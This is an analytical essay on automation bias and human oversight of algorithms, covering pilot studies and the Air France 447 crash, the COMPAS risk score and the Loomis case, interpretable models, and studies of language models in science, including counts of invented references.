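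Students with a few minutes' training don't represent airline crews well, but professional pilots have made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots still shut down an engine, though they later wrote that such a message alone was not sufficient evidence.

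The obvious remedies had mixed results. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and two people working together missed as much as one person alone. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make professional pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they reanalysed the data, and such pilots may simply be more careful people. Some pilots also remembered confirming signs that had never appeared, so an airline cannot rely on a crew's own account of what it checked.

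### Which flying skills last

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, first with the automation on and then with parts of it off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. The researchers compared it with the autopilot only during the arrival, the first of three phases of the flight. In that phase, the pilots strayed from 10 per cent of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet when flying by hand and from 2 per cent with the autopilot on, a difference that could be due to chance. Their speed control was weaker when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed by more than 10 knots on 12 of 32 speed assignments.

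Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, pilots had to work from paper charts and radio beacons, which they had all learned to do in training but none had practised since. Only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height. They could still operate the equipment, but they made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

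The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have announced instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but often did not compare the faulty instrument with the others. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more.

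The findings of Casner's team fit a 1971 study in which pilots stopped flying for four months and lost much more of their mental skill than of their hand-eye skill. But the team did not have their pilots' earlier scores, or a comparison group who had flown without automation, so the experiment cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, or why. Some may never have been good at diagnosing false instrument readings. The test was also harsher than normal flying, because the co-pilot was told not to point out mistakes.

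Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). From this, the researchers suggest that these pilots lose practice because they habitually stop following the flight when the computer is navigating. That is plausible, but a pilot who was tired that day would also have drifted off and made mistakes, and the two explanations are hard to separate with 16 people.

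### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012, after search teams had recovered the flight recorders.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. At 2:10:05 ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers found that the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The cure is to lower the nose.)

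The aircraft had been flying level, and small, careful corrections would have kept it there. The co-pilot at the controls instead raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to go down, but he only partly complied. The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds.

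The stall warning began at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds. Neither man mentioned it. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

The design of the warning made the stall harder to recognise. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the system rejected its readings of the wing's angle to the air, and without them the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, as though lowering the nose had been a mistake.

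The BEA listed other contributing causes:

- Neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.
- No message told the crew plainly that the speed measurements disagreed.
- The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, kept disappearing and returning, and at times pointed upwards.
- The co-pilot may have believed that he was flying too fast, or that an Airbus could not stall.
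- Surprise and confusion broke down the division of work between the two men.

### What the accident is evidence for

The crash closely matches Bainbridge's argument in one respect. The automation flew the easy part of the flight, then handed control to the pilots without warning, at night, in turbulence and near the limits of the aircraft. The crash fits her argument about skill less well. The operator Bainbridge describes loses an ability he once had, but these co-pilots had never learned to fly by hand at that altitude, so practising old skills more often would not have been enough.

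The crew had only seconds to work out which automatic system to trust and which to distrust, so this was not simply a case of trusting a machine too much. The co-pilot may have followed the flight director when he should have ignored it, and he ignored, or did not take in, a correct stall warning. The BEA found that crews in similar incidents had often doubted this warning, and two brief soundings at the start of the emergency may have made it seem false.

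Less automated aircraft have crashed in much the same way. In December 1974 ice blocked the Pitot probes of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 as it climbed out of New York. The crew thought they were going too fast, raised the nose and stalled, and all three people on board died. False airspeed readings can mislead even pilots who fly by hand every day, so the Air France 447 crew's confusion cannot all be due to automation.

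Air France also had warnings that such failures were becoming common. Captains on its A330 and A340 fleet reported nine incidents of unreliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline later found six more that nobody had reported as such. Crews kept control in all of them. Air France judged in autumn 2008 that the incidents posed no immediate danger, though it later decided to replace the probes. The first aircraft got new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

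Those safe outcomes were weaker evidence than they looked. By the rule for estimating a failure rate from a run of successes, nine recoveries out of nine are compatible with crews losing control in as many as 28 per cent of such incidents. The safety case also assumed that crews would apply the procedure for lost airspeed. According to the BEA, the crews who survived had repeatedly failed to do so, and nobody in the industry had noticed.

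### Accident rates

Defenders of automation can point out that flying became far safer as automation spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of death fell about 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Automation does not explain all of this improvement, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training also improved. A better comparison is between types of aircraft flying at the same time. In Airbus's accident statistics, airliners whose computers guard against stalling have fewer fatal losses of control per flight than the generation before them. Airbus sells such aircraft, and richer airlines with better training may be more likely to fly them, but the difference is large and in the expected direction.

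As with errors in diagnosis, a sceptic has to compare these crashes with the ones that would happen without automation, but investigators have no record of the crashes that automation prevents. Suppose that airliners would crash once in a million flights if flown by hand and once in ten million if automated. Over 100 million flights, automation would prevent 90 crashes and leave 10. Even if investigators rightly blamed lost skill for all 10, removing automation would mean 90 more crashes.

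This is a strong argument against reducing automation in cruise, but it doesn't address Bainbridge's question of what the operator needs once the automation is there. An airline can keep its autopilots and still try to prevent some of the remaining 10 crashes, which is the approach aviation has taken.

### Practice, displays and the second pilot

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was "laughable", giving them time on a simulator. Aviation has adopted both. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. The same year it issued a rule that gave airlines until March 2019 to train crews in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. European regulators brought in similar training.

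The kind of practice pilots do matters. Of Casner's 16 pilots, 11 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to maintain their skills, but only two also switched off the flight director, so the other nine were practising following a computer's steering commands. Casner's team doubted that this maintains the habit of scanning the instruments, and it does not help with navigation or diagnosis. Pilots who said their regular training included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest when the instruments failed.

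A likely reason is that they had practised a few familiar failures. The BEA criticised simulator sessions in which trainees know what is coming. The Air France co-pilots had practised stalls, but at low altitude and when they expected the warning. The BEA therefore asked European regulators to require high-altitude stall exercises and surprise in training scenarios. Surprise is hard to maintain because pilots tell one another about the scenarios. Bainbridge had also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainers have to teach general ways of working through a problem.

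Designers can also make a failure easier to understand. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and the A330's did so only partly. The crew knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but had to work out why. The BEA asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the wing's angle to the air, and to make the flight director disappear or give correct guidance during a stall warning. Airbus offers a backup speed scale that uses this angle when the probes fail.

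Each remedy has drawbacks. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to the profession's usual tools, including training, procedures and design, and argue that these too can worsen the problems they are meant to reduce. Air France 447 gives some support for this, because the crew had so many messages and sounds to deal with that they might have missed another alarm as well. Hand-flying with passengers on board also adds a little risk now to reduce the risk in a later emergency, and nobody has measured that trade-off well.

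Manufacturers had proposed that on long flights one pilot could rest during cruise while the other flew alone, and regulators have recently had to decide whether automation is good enough to replace the resting pilot. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in June 2025, concluded that with present cockpits nobody could show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off, and a colleague who has just woken up is slow to take over.

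The evidence that a second pilot catches errors is less clear. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs missed as much as individuals. On Air France Flight 447, the second co-pilot noticed that the aircraft was climbing when it should not have been. The BEA judged that his instructions, though imprecise, would have been enough in the short term if his colleague had followed them.

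## Risk scores in criminal courts

American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely somebody is to be arrested again. The best known is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. A defendant who doubts a score often has nothing to compare it with, because the company that sells the score keeps its method secret.

### The COMPAS score

Northpointe, a company now called Equivant, developed COMPAS in the 1990s. Staff answer 137 questions using the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Many questions concern past arrests and sentences. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two of the others: whether the defendant's parents were ever sent to jail, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The program then scores the defendant from 1 to 10 on the risk of general reoffending, violent reoffending and misconduct before trial.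 Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

The score is a rank within a comparison group. An 8 means that the defendant's answers look riskier than those of about 70 per cent of the group, not that the defendant has an 80 per cent chance of arrest.

Wisconsin's corrections department adopted the risk-scoring tool COMPAS in 2012 to help its officers decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them. Officers also attached the scores to the background reports that judges read before sentencing, so the scores came to influence who went to prison.

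### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS scales. The report containing the scores warned that they were not meant to determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

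Eric Loomis appealed, mainly because he could not check the accuracy of a risk score whose method was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. The court noted that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any mistakes (FindLaw, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*). The trial judge had also said after sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

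Checking the answers is useful but may not be enough. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described how a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an almost perfect record of rehabilitation, after he received a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez discovered that an official had answered one question wrongly, but he could not show that correcting the answer would change his score because he did not know how much it counted.

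Secrecy also hampered the Wisconsin court. Loomis objected that COMPAS considered his sex, and the two sides disagreed about how. He thought it might treat being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared men with other men. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, but it did not establish which side was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the court's poor understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The court had refused a brief from Northpointe that might have helped.

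The ruling does restrict how judges use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing the score has to warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the facts and calculates the score;
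- the score identifies high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people;
- some studies have asked whether it rates too many members of minorities as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's own population, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
- its makers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The warnings are sensible, but a judge who reads them still does not know whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low. The doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice from language models even though they had just learned about the models' weaknesses. No one can verify the trial judge's statement that the score made no difference. He may well have been right, but people are poor at identifying what influenced them, as the pilots showed when they remembered signs of an engine fire that were not there.

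### COMPAS against lay people

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts its finding that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher-risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have been rated lower-risk. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Statisticians then proved that when the groups' rearrest rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot both meet that standard and have equal error rates for the two groups.

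Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people. They paid 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to read short descriptions of 50 defendants each, drawn from 1,000 of the Broward County defendants. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* lists the seven facts in each description: sex, age, the charge, its degree, and three totals for earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

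On average, participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend 62.1 per cent of the time, and COMPAS did so 65.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers pooled the participants' answers about each defendant, the pooled answers were right 67.0 per cent of the time. Anyone who predicted that no defendant would reoffend would have been right about 52 per cent of the time.

A standard statistical model using the same seven facts was about as accurate as COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) gives the model's accuracy as 66.6 per cent, against 65.4 per cent for COMPAS. A model using only age and the number of previous convictions was right 67 per cent of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). These results are consistent with Dawes's work on simple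 models. The comparison slightly favours the simpler models, because the researchers fitted and tested them on records from the same county, while COMPAS was developed elsewhere.

Equivant said the study confirmed the validity of its score, Gizmodo reported. The company also said that most of the 137 questions measure a person's needs, such as housing or treatment, and that only six facts go into the risk score. If so, critics were wrong about how complicated the score was, but they could hardly have known because the company had not published how it was calculated.

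Others objected that the crowd was the wrong comparison, because one judge usually sentences a defendant. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* points out that the algorithm was more accurate than individuals and only as good as a group of 20.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Judges seldom learn promptly whether a forecast was right, and they must pick out the relevant facts from a thick file. The team ran new experiments with 645 participants. Some got no feedback, and some predicted arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer.

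| | Any crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants rearrested | 48% | 11% |
| Lay people right, no feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Lay people right, with feedback (last 10 of 50 answers) | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS right | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' simple model right | 68% | 89% |
| Right if one always predicts "no arrest" | 52% | 89% |

The first column largely reproduces the 2018 result. In the second, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS because they predicted too many arrests, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. Predicting that nobody would be arrested would match COMPAS's 89 per cent.

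A better test for rare events is whether a forecaster ranks the riskier people higher. Lin and colleagues ran this test with records from another questionnaire, the LSI-R, and gave some participants ten additional facts about each person, such as their work, education and drinking. In one set of 1,954 people on probation, the half that participants considered riskier included 58 per cent of those who later went back to prison, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The riskier half included 74 per cent of them when ranked by the LSI-R and 80 per cent when ranked by a statistical model. The extra facts improved the model's ranking but barely improved the participants'.

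Farid told Scientific American, in *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, that the team had taken feedback too literally, because judges and probation officers learn a lot about people over the years. But judges see the people who reoffend back in court and rarely hear about those who don't, which could lead them to overestimate risk. Neither study tested judges, and Sharad Goel, one of Lin's colleagues, warned against treating the result as general permission to use algorithms. He noted that the data record arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

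On balance, the 2020 study supports the older finding that formulas predict better than unaided people. It does not support keeping the formula secret, because the team's own model used only a few ordinary facts and did at least as well as COMPAS in both columns of the table.

### Explaining a model or making it interpretable

One response to an opaque model is to keep using it and explain its results, usually by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that this is a mistake wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. She argued that such decisions should use an interpretable model, which is simple enough in form for people to follow how it gets from the facts to the result.

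Rudin argues that an explanation of a model must differ from the model somewhere, because a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 per cent of defendants gives the other 10 per cent reasons for a result they did not get. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That goes a little too far, because anyone with both outputs can see when they disagree. It is harder to detect an explanation that reaches the same result as the model for different reasons, because the outputs match.

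Suppose a model uses age and criminal record but not race. In American data both are correlated with race, so an imitation that uses race may reproduce most of the model's results. It would then tell a defendant that he is high-risk because he is black, which is false as an account of the calculation, though the model may still harm black defendants. Agreement between the two models' results cannot expose this error. (A language model's chain of thought can mislead in the same way.)

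Rudin's alternative to COMPAS for predicting arrest within two years has three rules. It predicts arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, or if the defendant has more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS.

A program called CORELS found them by searching for the list that minimises

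error rate + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, for instance, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to discard large groups of lists that cannot contain the best one.

A judge who reads the rules will see that they predict a future arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, and can object. She will also see that they ignore the seriousness of the present crime. Rudin says COMPAS ignores it too, and suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already accounts for the crime's seriousness may give the crime too little weight. Even a judge who knows the score leaves it out has to guess how far to adjust.

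Rudin also points out that COMPAS, which experts designed by hand, would probably be interpretable if Equivant published it. Her argument against added explanations matters more for models that nobody can understand even with access to the code.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of what an interpretable model can reveal comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the United States tried in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum.

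Another team on the project had trained a system that produced readable rules, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Hospitals knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The hospital needed to know how patients would fare without this care, but the data only recorded how they fared with it. If the hospital had used the model to choose whom to send home, it would have removed the treatment that made these patients look safe.

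The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns they did not know to look for. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received faster treatment and therefore look low-risk. They chose logistic regression for use on patients, although the neural networks were more accurate.

Twenty years later, Caruana's team returned to 14,199 of these patients with a model that is both flexible and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact:

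risk = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + …

The model learns a separate curve for each fact, and a doctor can inspect each one on its own. The team's best version also had ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer, which people can read as coloured maps. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also looked suspicious. Experts can set the curve for any of these to zero or redraw it without retraining the rest of the model.

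Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs repair only when doctors use it to decide on that care. Courts have a similar problem. If close supervision by probation officers prevents crimes in one group of offenders, that group will look safe in the data, and a judge who relies on the score may release its members without supervision.

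### Objections to interpretable models

The most common objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Rudin replies that the difference is usually small when the data are meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests, and that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model. The later pneumonia study supports her, with an AUC of 0.857 for the readable model, 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The evidence for her view is strong for predicting rearrest but weaker for images and language. The AI readers in the Swedish breast-screening trial worked from pixels, and a patient might reasonably prefer an opaque system if it were more likely to find her cancer.

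Legible models can also mislead their readers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had more to take in. A reader may also mistake a pattern for a cause and conclude, for example, that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Caruana's team avoided this error because they knew how hospitals treat asthma, which the graph did not show. Readable models therefore help mainly people with the knowledge and time to question them.

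Defenders of algorithms add that human judges are opaque too. A judge may sincerely say that she gave a long sentence because of the defendant's record, when the real reason was that his manner irritated her. Nobody can repeat her decision with only the defendant's manner changed, but anyone with access to a formula can change one fact and see how the score changes. This is a good argument only for formulas that outsiders can run. Outsiders can't test a secret score this way, and it doesn't come with the reasons that a judge must give and an appeal court can review. It also repeats any mistake in every court that uses it.

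### Explanations for defendants and for experts

Unlike the pneumonia researchers, Rodríguez wanted to contest one decision, so he needed to know which answers had counted against him and whether correcting one would have changed the result. A statement such as "with two fewer arrests your score would have been medium" would have helped him even if the rest of the formula stayed secret. Rudin is sceptical of such statements, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a result differs from person to person and may not be the one that matters to the person concerned.

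The pneumonia researchers wanted to find errors that affect many people, and explanations of single cases are poorly suited to that. A patient with asthma could have received an accurate explanation that the model rated her risk as low partly because of her asthma, and gone home reassured. To find the error, someone had to see the pattern across all patients and know enough medicine to distrust it.

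Experts can also find errors by testing a score from outside, as ProPublica, Dressel and Farid, and Lin's team did with COMPAS and hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model. Such tests can show how often a score is wrong, but Loomis could not have used them to find out whether his own score was wrong. To be fair to defendants, a court therefore needs both outside tests and a way to contest individual scores. Courts may need both more than hospitals do, because British citizens' juries ranked accuracy above explanation in medicine but not in criminal justice.

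### What the law requires

Loomis is still the law in Wisconsin, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017. A 2019 Idaho law takes the opposite approach to secrecy. It opens the data and records behind pretrial risk scores to public inspection, lets defendants see the calculations for their own scores, and forbids companies to withhold this material as a trade secret.

In August 2025 the committee that drafts the federal courts' rules published a proposed Rule 707. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The proposal has not taken effect, and it would do little to help a defendant like Loomis, because the federal rules of evidence generally do not apply to bail and sentencing hearings.

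Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Other systems that police and similar authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk. When a decision is based on a high-risk system, the Act provides a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, had not come into force by autumn 2026.

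The EU's Court of Justice ruled on trade secrets in automated decisions in February 2025. An Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach its result, and that the formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might suffice. A company that claims a trade secret must give the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's. The case concerned data-protection law for private companies, and separate rules cover criminal courts.

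None of these laws requires the model itself to be interpretable. Rudin proposed banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she proposed requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate an interpretable one would be. Researchers have already made that comparison for COMPAS.

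## Language models in scientific research

Scientists who delegate their work to machines may end up with correct results that nobody understands. This matters less in courts and hospitals because a judge, for example, can use an accurate risk score without knowing why people reoffend, while a criminologist is supposed to find out why. By 2026 many scientists were using language models to search the literature, write code and draft papers, and a few had tried handing over whole projects.

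### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, gave this worry its best-known form. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and the Princeton psychologist M. J. Crockett read recent papers by scientists who were enthusiastic about AI, and found that they imagined four roles for it:

- An oracle reads and summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses.
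- A surrogate supplies data that are slow or expensive to collect, for instance by answering a survey in place of people.
- A quant analyses data too large or complex for people to handle.
- An arbiter judges papers and grant proposals, or predicts which findings other laboratories will be able to repeat.

Each role increases the demand for the others. Surrogates produce data for quants to analyse, and the resulting papers need arbiters to judge and oracles to summarise them. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists trust such tools because the tools seem free of human weaknesses such as fatigue and favouritism, and that this trust leaves scientists open to three illusions.

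People under the illusion of explanatory depth think they understand something better than they do. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, even though they hadn't learned how it worked. A scientist can make the same mistake with a model that predicts well. For example, someone could have falsely concluded from the pneumonia models' accurate predictions that asthma protects people.

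Researchers are under an illusion of exploratory breadth when they believe they are considering every hypothesis worth testing but are considering only those that suit their tools. Messeri and Crockett cite a precedent that did not involve AI. When social scientists moved their studies online, they used more questionnaires and observed less behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to run in a browser. If they replaced volunteers with language models, they would probably study even less of what people do when they are hungry, frightened or in a crowd.

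Scientists under the illusion of objectivity think that a tool has no point of view or can represent everyone's. If a psychologist has a language model answer a questionnaire as 500 Peruvian farmers, the answers look varied, but they derive from what other people, few of them Peruvian farmers, have written. A colleague who interviewed 50 farmers would at least know which villages she had missed.

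Messeri and Crockett expect AI tools to narrow science. Research that suits AI becomes cheaper and faster, the scientists who do it publish more, and others follow them. They call the result a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. They see little risk when a scientist uses a model to write code she could have written herself. But even competent users add to the monoculture, because their higher output encourages others to work the same way.

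The experiments behind this argument mostly tested members of the public, not scientists. The link between the illusions and the narrowing of research is also weaker than it looks, because incentives alone could cause the narrowing. Scientists who knew that their field was neglecting important questions might still choose quick projects to get the publications they need for a job. The illusions would make the narrowing harder to notice.

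### Whether science is narrowing

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for such a pattern in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. The study, which *Nature* published in January 2026, covers biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. The team trained a program to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and checked its results against experts' judgements of a sample. The program identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

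Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead a project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the rest.

To compare the range of topics, the team represented each paper as a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the spread of each batch. The spread was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of their subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The team concluded that AI draws scientists towards popular problems with plenty of data, where they work without building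 on each other's results.

The figures for individual output probably overstate how much AI helps a scientist's career. The team classed scientists as AI users if they had published at least one paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to meet that test. If every paper had the same 0.75 per cent chance of using AI, a scientist with 40 papers would be about nine times as likely to count as an AI user as one with 4, even if AI made nobody more productive. The advantage remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

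The narrowing is even less certain. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers and did not compare science before and after AI. Papers that share a method tend to resemble one another, if only because their abstracts use the same words, so papers that all used the same kind of microscope might also cover a narrower range than average. A new group of narrow papers cannot shrink the range of science unless its authors would otherwise have worked on something else. The papers citing a given AI paper also ranged 3.46 per cent more widely than those citing a non-AI paper, which suggests broadening rather than narrowing.

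Most of this research also predates language models. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique invented in 1901, is among the most common "AI" methods in the data, and the team describe their results for the years since 2023 as preliminary. The study is therefore better evidence about AI that analyses data than about AI that searches and summarises the literature.

### References to papers that do not exist

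Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors. Anyone can look up a reference, so researchers can use invented ones to estimate how often scientists pass on a model's output without checking it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched two large databases for each title, used a language model to set aside websites and repair misread titles, and then tried Google Scholar. Because a few real references fail to match, owing to misprints or obscure sources, the team took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only failures above that rate.

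By August 2025 the excess was between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of references in three of the collections and 1.9 per cent in SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The team estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in the whole of 2025, but this figure is far less precise than it looks because they assumed the trend up to August continued until December. The method cannot identify which references are invented or prove that a language model invented them, although the excess was larger in papers whose wording showed signs of AI writing.

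Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used a stricter method in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked whether the identifying numbers in 97 million references led to the papers cited. When a number did not, they searched for the paper's title. According to Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. It reached one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

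Zhao and colleagues estimated that PubMed Central had 8,140 invented references for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Much of the gap is probably due to invented references without an identifying number, which Topaz's team left out. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz's team estimated how many of the references they flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed. Their count is best read as a minimum. They also could not determine what caused the fabrications, some of which may come from paper mills, which sell fake research.

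Counts at computer science conferences also show a rise:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference.
- *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. The count comes from GPTZero, a company that sells detection software.
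- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 at the same conference in 2026, all verified by hand.

Most papers contain no invented references, and those that do usually have only a few among many real ones. A paper with an invented reference may still have sound results, but its author cannot have read the cited work, which raises doubts about the other references. Citing a real paper for a claim it does not support is harder to detect, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it is more common.

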